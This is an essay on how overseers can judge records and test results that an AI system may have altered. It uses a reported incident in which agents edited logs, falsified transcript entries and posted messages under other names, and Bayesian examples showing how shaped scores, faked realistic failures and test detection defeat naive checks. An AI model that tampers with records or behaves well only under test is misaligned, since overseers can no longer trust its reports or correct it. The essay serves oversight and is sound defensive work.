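When an AI system may have altered the evidence, an overseer should first sort the records by whether the system could write to them. The table does this for the Hugging Face incident, starting with the records the agents could change most easily.

| Record | What the agents could do to it |
|---|---|
| Log files in an agent's own workspace | Edit or delete them, and many agents tried |
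| Chain of thought | Write all of it, though METR saw no attempt to falsify it |
| Actions and results in the transcripts | Falsify new entries, but apparently not change old ones |
| Message archive | Add messages under any name; possibly change old ones after gaining administrator access |
| Hugging Face's records | Possibly change some, on the systems they had broken into |
| Exact action times that OpenAI looked up | Nothing that either report describes |

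The ranking doesn't match how much the reviewers learned from each record. The chain of thought is near the top of the table because the agents wrote all of it, yet it was one of the most informative sources. The reviewers could use it because the agents seemed to have no interest in falsifying it. The next model, or an agent that expects a human reader, might have such an interest. Hugging Face's records would be useful whatever the agents wanted, as long as the agents could not reach them.

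The agent's ability to alter the log matters most for entries that favour the agent. Suppose a log records harmless commands correctly almost every time, but mistakenly records 1 in 1,000 harmful commands as harmless. An entry showing a harmless command then favours innocence by about 1,000 to 1. If the agent can also disguise 5% of its harmful commands as harmless, the ratio falls to about 20 to 1. An entry showing a harmful command remains almost as strong as evidence, because the agent has little reason to incriminate itself.

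The overseer also needs to know when the system gained access and when the copy under review was made. A copy of the message archive from 14 July, stored where the agents could not reach it, would have been better evidence than the one from 20 July. Hashes and append-only logs help for the same reason.

The same question applies to summaries of the records. Hugging Face's logs may be out of an agent's reach, but if GPT-5.6 Sol summarises them, the overseer is reading text written by a model that took part in the attack.

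## Deciding how much to discount and what to check next

An overseer who knows which records an AI system could have altered still has to decide how much to trust them, and whether to approve the system, reject it or check something else. The calculation extends the one for unanimous witnesses in the line-up example, where bias was equally likely whether the suspect was innocent or guilty. An AI system's test results are more likely to be shaped, meaning that somebody or the system itself has fabricated or selected them, if the system is unsafe.

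Suppose a developer reports the results of a safety test with 100 questions. The numbers in this example are illustrative:

- Before the test, the overseer thinks there is an 80% chance that the system is safe.
- A safe system honestly passes each question 95% of the time, and an unsafe one 70% of the time.
- Shaped results show a pass 99.9% of the time, whether or not the system is safe.
- The chance of shaping is 0.1% if the system is safe and 5% if it is unsafe.

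Of 10,000 such systems, 8,000 are safe and 2,000 are not. Nearly all the safe ones have honest results, and about 47 of those pass all 100 questions. The other eight have shaped results, and about seven of them show a perfect score. Among the unsafe systems, 1,900 have honest results and practically none of those pass all 100 questions, but about 90 of the 100 with shaped results show a perfect score. So only about 54 of the 144 perfect scores, or 38%, belong to safe systems.

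For n passes in a row, the odds that the system is safe are:

0.8 × (0.999 × 0.95^n + 0.001 × 0.999^n) to 0.2 × (0.95 × 0.7^n + 0.05 × 0.999^n)

Confidence peaks at about 97% after 13 straight passes, then falls to 95% after 30, 38% after 100 and 8% after 200. A score of 95 out of 100 gives confidence well over 99.9%, because this kind of shaping would almost never leave five failures in the results. A single failure in 100 raises confidence from 38% to about 96%.

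Gunn and colleagues conclude that a decision rule needs an upper limit as well as a lower one when this sort of failure is possible and a wrong decision would have serious consequences. If the overseer in this example wants to be 95% sure, scores from 87 to 99 are good enough, but a score of 100 needs an explanation.

### Adding failures for realism

Anyone who knows about the upper limit can avoid it by reporting 95 passes. Suppose the shaped results include failures at the same rate as a safe system's honest results. About 18% of safe systems score exactly 95, and so do about 18% of the unsafe systems with shaped results. The score is equally likely in both groups, so the odds of safety are 8,000 to 100, or 80 to 1, which is a probability of about 98.8%.

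A longer test would not help. A hundred questions are already enough to identify nearly all the unsafe systems with honest results, and the 100 unsafe systems with shaped results will look safe however many questions the developer adds. This kind of evidence therefore cannot support a figure above 98.8%.

Whether 98.8% is enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If approving an unsafe system would do 20 times as much harm as holding back a safe one, approval makes sense once the odds of safety exceed 20 to 1, so 98.8%, or about 80 to 1, is ample. If it would do 1,000 times as much harm, the odds have to exceed 1,000 to 1, and no score on this test can raise them that high.

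AI models have made realistic fabrication easier. In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) used customised versions of GPT to invent medical data, then checked it for statistical signs of fabrication. Refined datasets had 29.3% fewer such signs than unrefined ones, and four of them passed as authentic, but others still had flaws such as suspiciously shaped distributions.

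Those flaws are a reason to ask for more detail than a total score. Genuine failures tend to fall on the harder questions, and a forger who scatters five failures at random will miss that pattern. But a forger with access to a safe system's real results could copy it, so asking for detailed data makes fabrication harder but not impossible.

A system can also produce realistic results without altering any record, by behaving well only when it detects a test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. Such deception can also arise without anyone intending it. In another of the paper's examples, researchers tried to stop simulated organisms from copying themselves too fast by checking them at particular times, and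 the organisms evolved to copy themselves slowly during the checks and fast the rest of the time.

Kovařík and colleagues also show how far a simple safety argument can understate the risk of misalignment. In one example, a company thinks there is an even chance that its coding assistant is misaligned, meaning it has goals its developer did not want. The company assumes that a misaligned assistant would write insecure code in 1% of tasks. After 1,000 clean tests, the odds of misalignment appear to fall below 1 in 20,000. But if just 1% of misaligned assistants recognise every test and behave well in it, the odds fall only to about 1 in 100, and more tests of the same kind can't reduce them further.

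Treating perfect scores as suspicious catches careless fabrication. If the forger is capable, or the system recognises when it is being tested, the overseer needs evidence that neither the system nor its developer can influence.

### What an outside check is worth

Suppose the overseer hires testers whom the developer doesn't know. After the developer has finished the system, the testers write a realistic new task and run it on their own computers. If safe systems pass this check 95% of the time and unsafe ones 30%, one pass has a likelihood ratio of about 3.2 in favor of safety.

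If the system had scored 100 out of 100 on the original test and careless shaping were possible, passing one outside check would raise the chance that it is safe from 38% to about 66%, and passing a second would raise it to about 86%. Failing the first outside check would lower it to 4%. Another hundred passes on the original test would lower it to 8%, so the overseer learns far more from one new task than from repeating the old ones.

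These figures treat the two outside checks as independent. If the same testers wrote both tasks and made both too easy in the same way, the second pass would add less evidence. The figures also assume that whoever shaped the original results couldn't arrange a pass on the outside checks. If they could, one pass would leave the figure at about 37%, slightly lower than before.

Outside checks can also raise the probability above the 98.8% ceiling. Starting from odds of 80 to 1, one passed check gives about 250 to 1, two give 800 to 1, and three give 2,500 to 1, which would be enough even for the overseer who needed 1,000 to 1.

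The overseer also needs to repeat the check on an AI system that changes after approval, because a change may not affect behaviour immediately. According to Kovařík's group, HP printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but began rejecting them several months after a software update. An outside check made the day after the update would have found nothing wrong.

Better still, the overseer can sometimes find out what produced the hundred passes. If the results are genuine, the system is almost certainly safe on these assumptions. If the grader was stuck on "pass" for innocent reasons, the test provides no evidence either way, and the chance of safety returns to 80%. If somebody shaped the results, it falls to about 7%, because shaping is much more common with unsafe systems. The 38% figure is an average over these three cases, and an hour inspecting the grader may be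 enough to rule one out.

### How much depends on the assumed rates

The two shaping rates are the weakest numbers in the example. The table varies the rate for unsafe systems but keeps the rate for safe ones at 0.1%. The middle columns assume careless shaping, and the last column assumes shaping that imitates honest failures.

| Chance of shaping if the system is unsafe | Safe, after 100 passes in 100 | Safe, after one outside pass as well | Safe, after 95 passes in 100 with imitation |
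|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 99% | 99.98% |
| 1% | 75% | 91% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 38% | 66% | 98.8% |
| 20% | 13% | 32% | 95.2% |

A perfect score can thus be strong evidence of safety or of danger, depending on how often developers of unsafe systems shape their results, which nobody has measured. The rate for safe systems also matters. If their developers shaped results 5% of the time, a perfect score would leave the chance of safety at about 82%, close to the estimate before the test.

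A rate taken from a real incident depends on which transcripts are counted. In the Hugging Face case, 7% of transcripts from agents that had used the message board contained false entries. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in all, so the 96 altered transcripts would be less than 1% of the total, although METR could not check the others for alterations.

Those agents also had an unusual reason to alter their transcripts, and most ran on a single research model. They got the technique for faking entries from the message board, so the 96 cases of tampering were not independent. Another system might have no reason or no way to alter its records.

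The example needs the rate of shaped results, which the 7% doesn't measure. The alterations METR found were trials, not faked passes, so there were no known shaped results. The search could have missed some, so the true rate for that incident could be lower or higher than 7%, and it would not transfer to a different model with a different task.

An overseer can still use the calculation by trying a range of rates. If the decision is the same at every rate from 0.1% to 20%, the exact rate doesn't matter. With 95 passes in 100 and a required confidence of 95%, every row of the table leads to approval. With a perfect score, the answer changes between the first row and the second, so the overseer should get an outside check instead of arguing about the rate.

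### The costs of suspicion

Of the 144 systems with perfect scores in the example, about 47 were safe and had honest results. Rejecting every perfect score would punish the developers of those systems for doing well and give every developer a reason to leave a few failures in, or to add some. Gunn and colleagues mention a similar problem for casinos, which would soon run out of customers if they always threw out gamblers on a winning streak.

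The risk of false suspicion grows as AI systems improve. If safe systems now pass each question 99.9% of the time but the overseer still expects 95%, then after a perfect score the overseer will put the chance that the system is safe at 38%, when it should be about 98.8%. Overseers therefore need to update their expected pass rates regularly, preferably using results from independently tested systems.

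Suspicion also takes time and money, mostly from the party that has to answer it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026) examines this problem at the International Criminal Court, where a smartphone video may be the main evidence of an atrocity. Saying that AI might have made the video is free, but answering the objection may require the original file, records from the platform that hosted it, laboratory work and an expert witness. If the court required all that for every video, it would lose evidence from witnesses who can't afford it.

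Dashti proposes that the party offering the video should first explain where it came from and how investigators preserved it. An objector who wants a closer examination must then give a reason specific to that video, such as inconsistent metadata or an unexplained edit, and not just the existence of AI. The objector doesn't have to prove that the video is fake, and the court should ask for less detail from the objector if the other side holds the original file. The judges should then respond in proportion to the doubt and state what it affects, such as whether they admit the video or only how much weight they give it.

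The court has not yet ruled on a fully developed objection of this kind, so nobody knows how well the proposal would work. The proposal is still a sensible model for AI oversight, especially because it allows for unequal access. An outside reviewer often can't point to a specific flaw in a log because the developer has supplied only a summary. In that case, the lack of detail is a reason to give the reviewer the log rather than dismiss the objection.

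Requiring specific reasons also restrains reviewers who would distrust a system whatever it did. They can call a perfect score fabricated, a poor score a failure and a score of 95 a clever imitation. In the example, a reviewer who is certain that every unsafe system's results would perfectly imitate a safe system's learns nothing from a score of 95 and stays at 80%. That position is consistent, but the reviewer must then accept some other evidence, because someone who can't name any check that would change their mind isn't weighing evidence.

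### The liar's dividend

General distrust also makes true accusations easier to deny. Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, coined the term "liar's dividend" for this effect. They pointed out that the better the public understands that videos can be faked, the more believable a guilty person becomes when claiming that a real video is fake. Warnings about altered AI logs could have the same effect. A developer faced with a damaging transcript could reply that agents are known to falsify transcripts.

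*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as the probability a reasonable person would give to a genuine recording being fake, which depends on how common they think fakes are. Suppose there are 1,000 genuine recordings and 50 fakes, and nobody can tell them apart. A person caught on a genuine recording can truthfully say that about 5% of recordings are fake. If the makers of 900 genuine recordings then add a digital signature that a forger can't copy, nobody can plausibly deny those. But the unsigned recordings now consist of 100 genuine ones and 50 fakes, so a denial of an unsigned recording has a one-in-three chance of being right.

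Signing therefore protects the people who do it and makes everyone else's evidence easier to deny. That pressure is reasonable for a large AI developer, which could easily store hashes of its logs with an outsider, but would be unfair to a small developer whose logs predate the practice. Dashti would treat a missing signature as neutral unless there is reason to think the record should have had one.

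Experiments suggest the dividend is real, at least with the public. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals, some followed by a false claim that the story was fake. For written reports, the claim raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations if it appealed to general uncertainty about the truth, and by 0.21 if it blamed political opponents. In one experiment, the claim cut the share of people who believed the politician had made the offending remark from 44% to about 35%. Earlier experiments in the series, which used a vaguer question, found no clear effect on belief.

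False denials mostly failed against video, with only one of four comparisons showing a gain in support. *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) found a larger effect. In that study, 182 people in Germany watched genuine videos of two American politicians slurring their words, along with a claim that the speaker was drunk. People who then read a claim that the video was a deepfake rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.0 for people who read an apology. They were also more likely to think that somebody had manipulated the video.

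This result is weaker than it looks, because an apology for being drunk may itself lower a politician's rating. Only about a sixth of the difference was linked to doubts about the video. No group saw the video without a response, so the experiment can't separate how much the denial raised ratings from how much the apology lowered them.

Neither study tested trained reviewers, who may be harder to persuade. But Schiff and colleagues found that denial worked best against written evidence, and most evidence about AI incidents is written. In another of their experiments, a fact-check removed the politician's gain from denial. An outside record of an agent's actions could likewise stop a developer from benefiting by disowning a true log. The reviewer can also ask who would have gained from faking the log.

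### An order of work

The order of the steps matters because each one is easier to do honestly, and often cheaper, before the next.

1. Before seeing any results, write down how often a safe system should pass, how much its scores should vary, and which scores would need an explanation. An overseer who has already seen 100 passes will find it easy to believe that 100 was always likely, or that it was always suspicious. The note should also say what evidence would be enough to approve the system.

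2. Look for shared faults before accusing anyone. Give the grader a blank answer and a plainly dangerous one, and check that it fails both. Find out whether the runs reused questions or stored answers, and whether several reports have the same origin. These checks may take only an hour, and if they reveal an innocent fault, the overseer can simply discard the results.

3. If the results still matter to the decision and somebody could have shaped them, get evidence from a source that neither the system nor the developer can influence. Choose a check that safe and unsafe systems would answer differently, and estimate how differently before running it. The overseer should arrange the check without revealing what prompted it. If no such check is possible, the overseer can limit how people use the system until one is.

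4. Record the reason for any discount. "Too good to be true" is not enough. The record should name the suspected cause, give a rough range for its probability, cite the facts that make it likely in this case, and say which conclusions it affects. It should also say what would remove the doubt, so that the developer can respond. Later reviewers can then compare the discounts across many decisions and see whether the overseer demanded more from results it disliked than from results it had hoped for.
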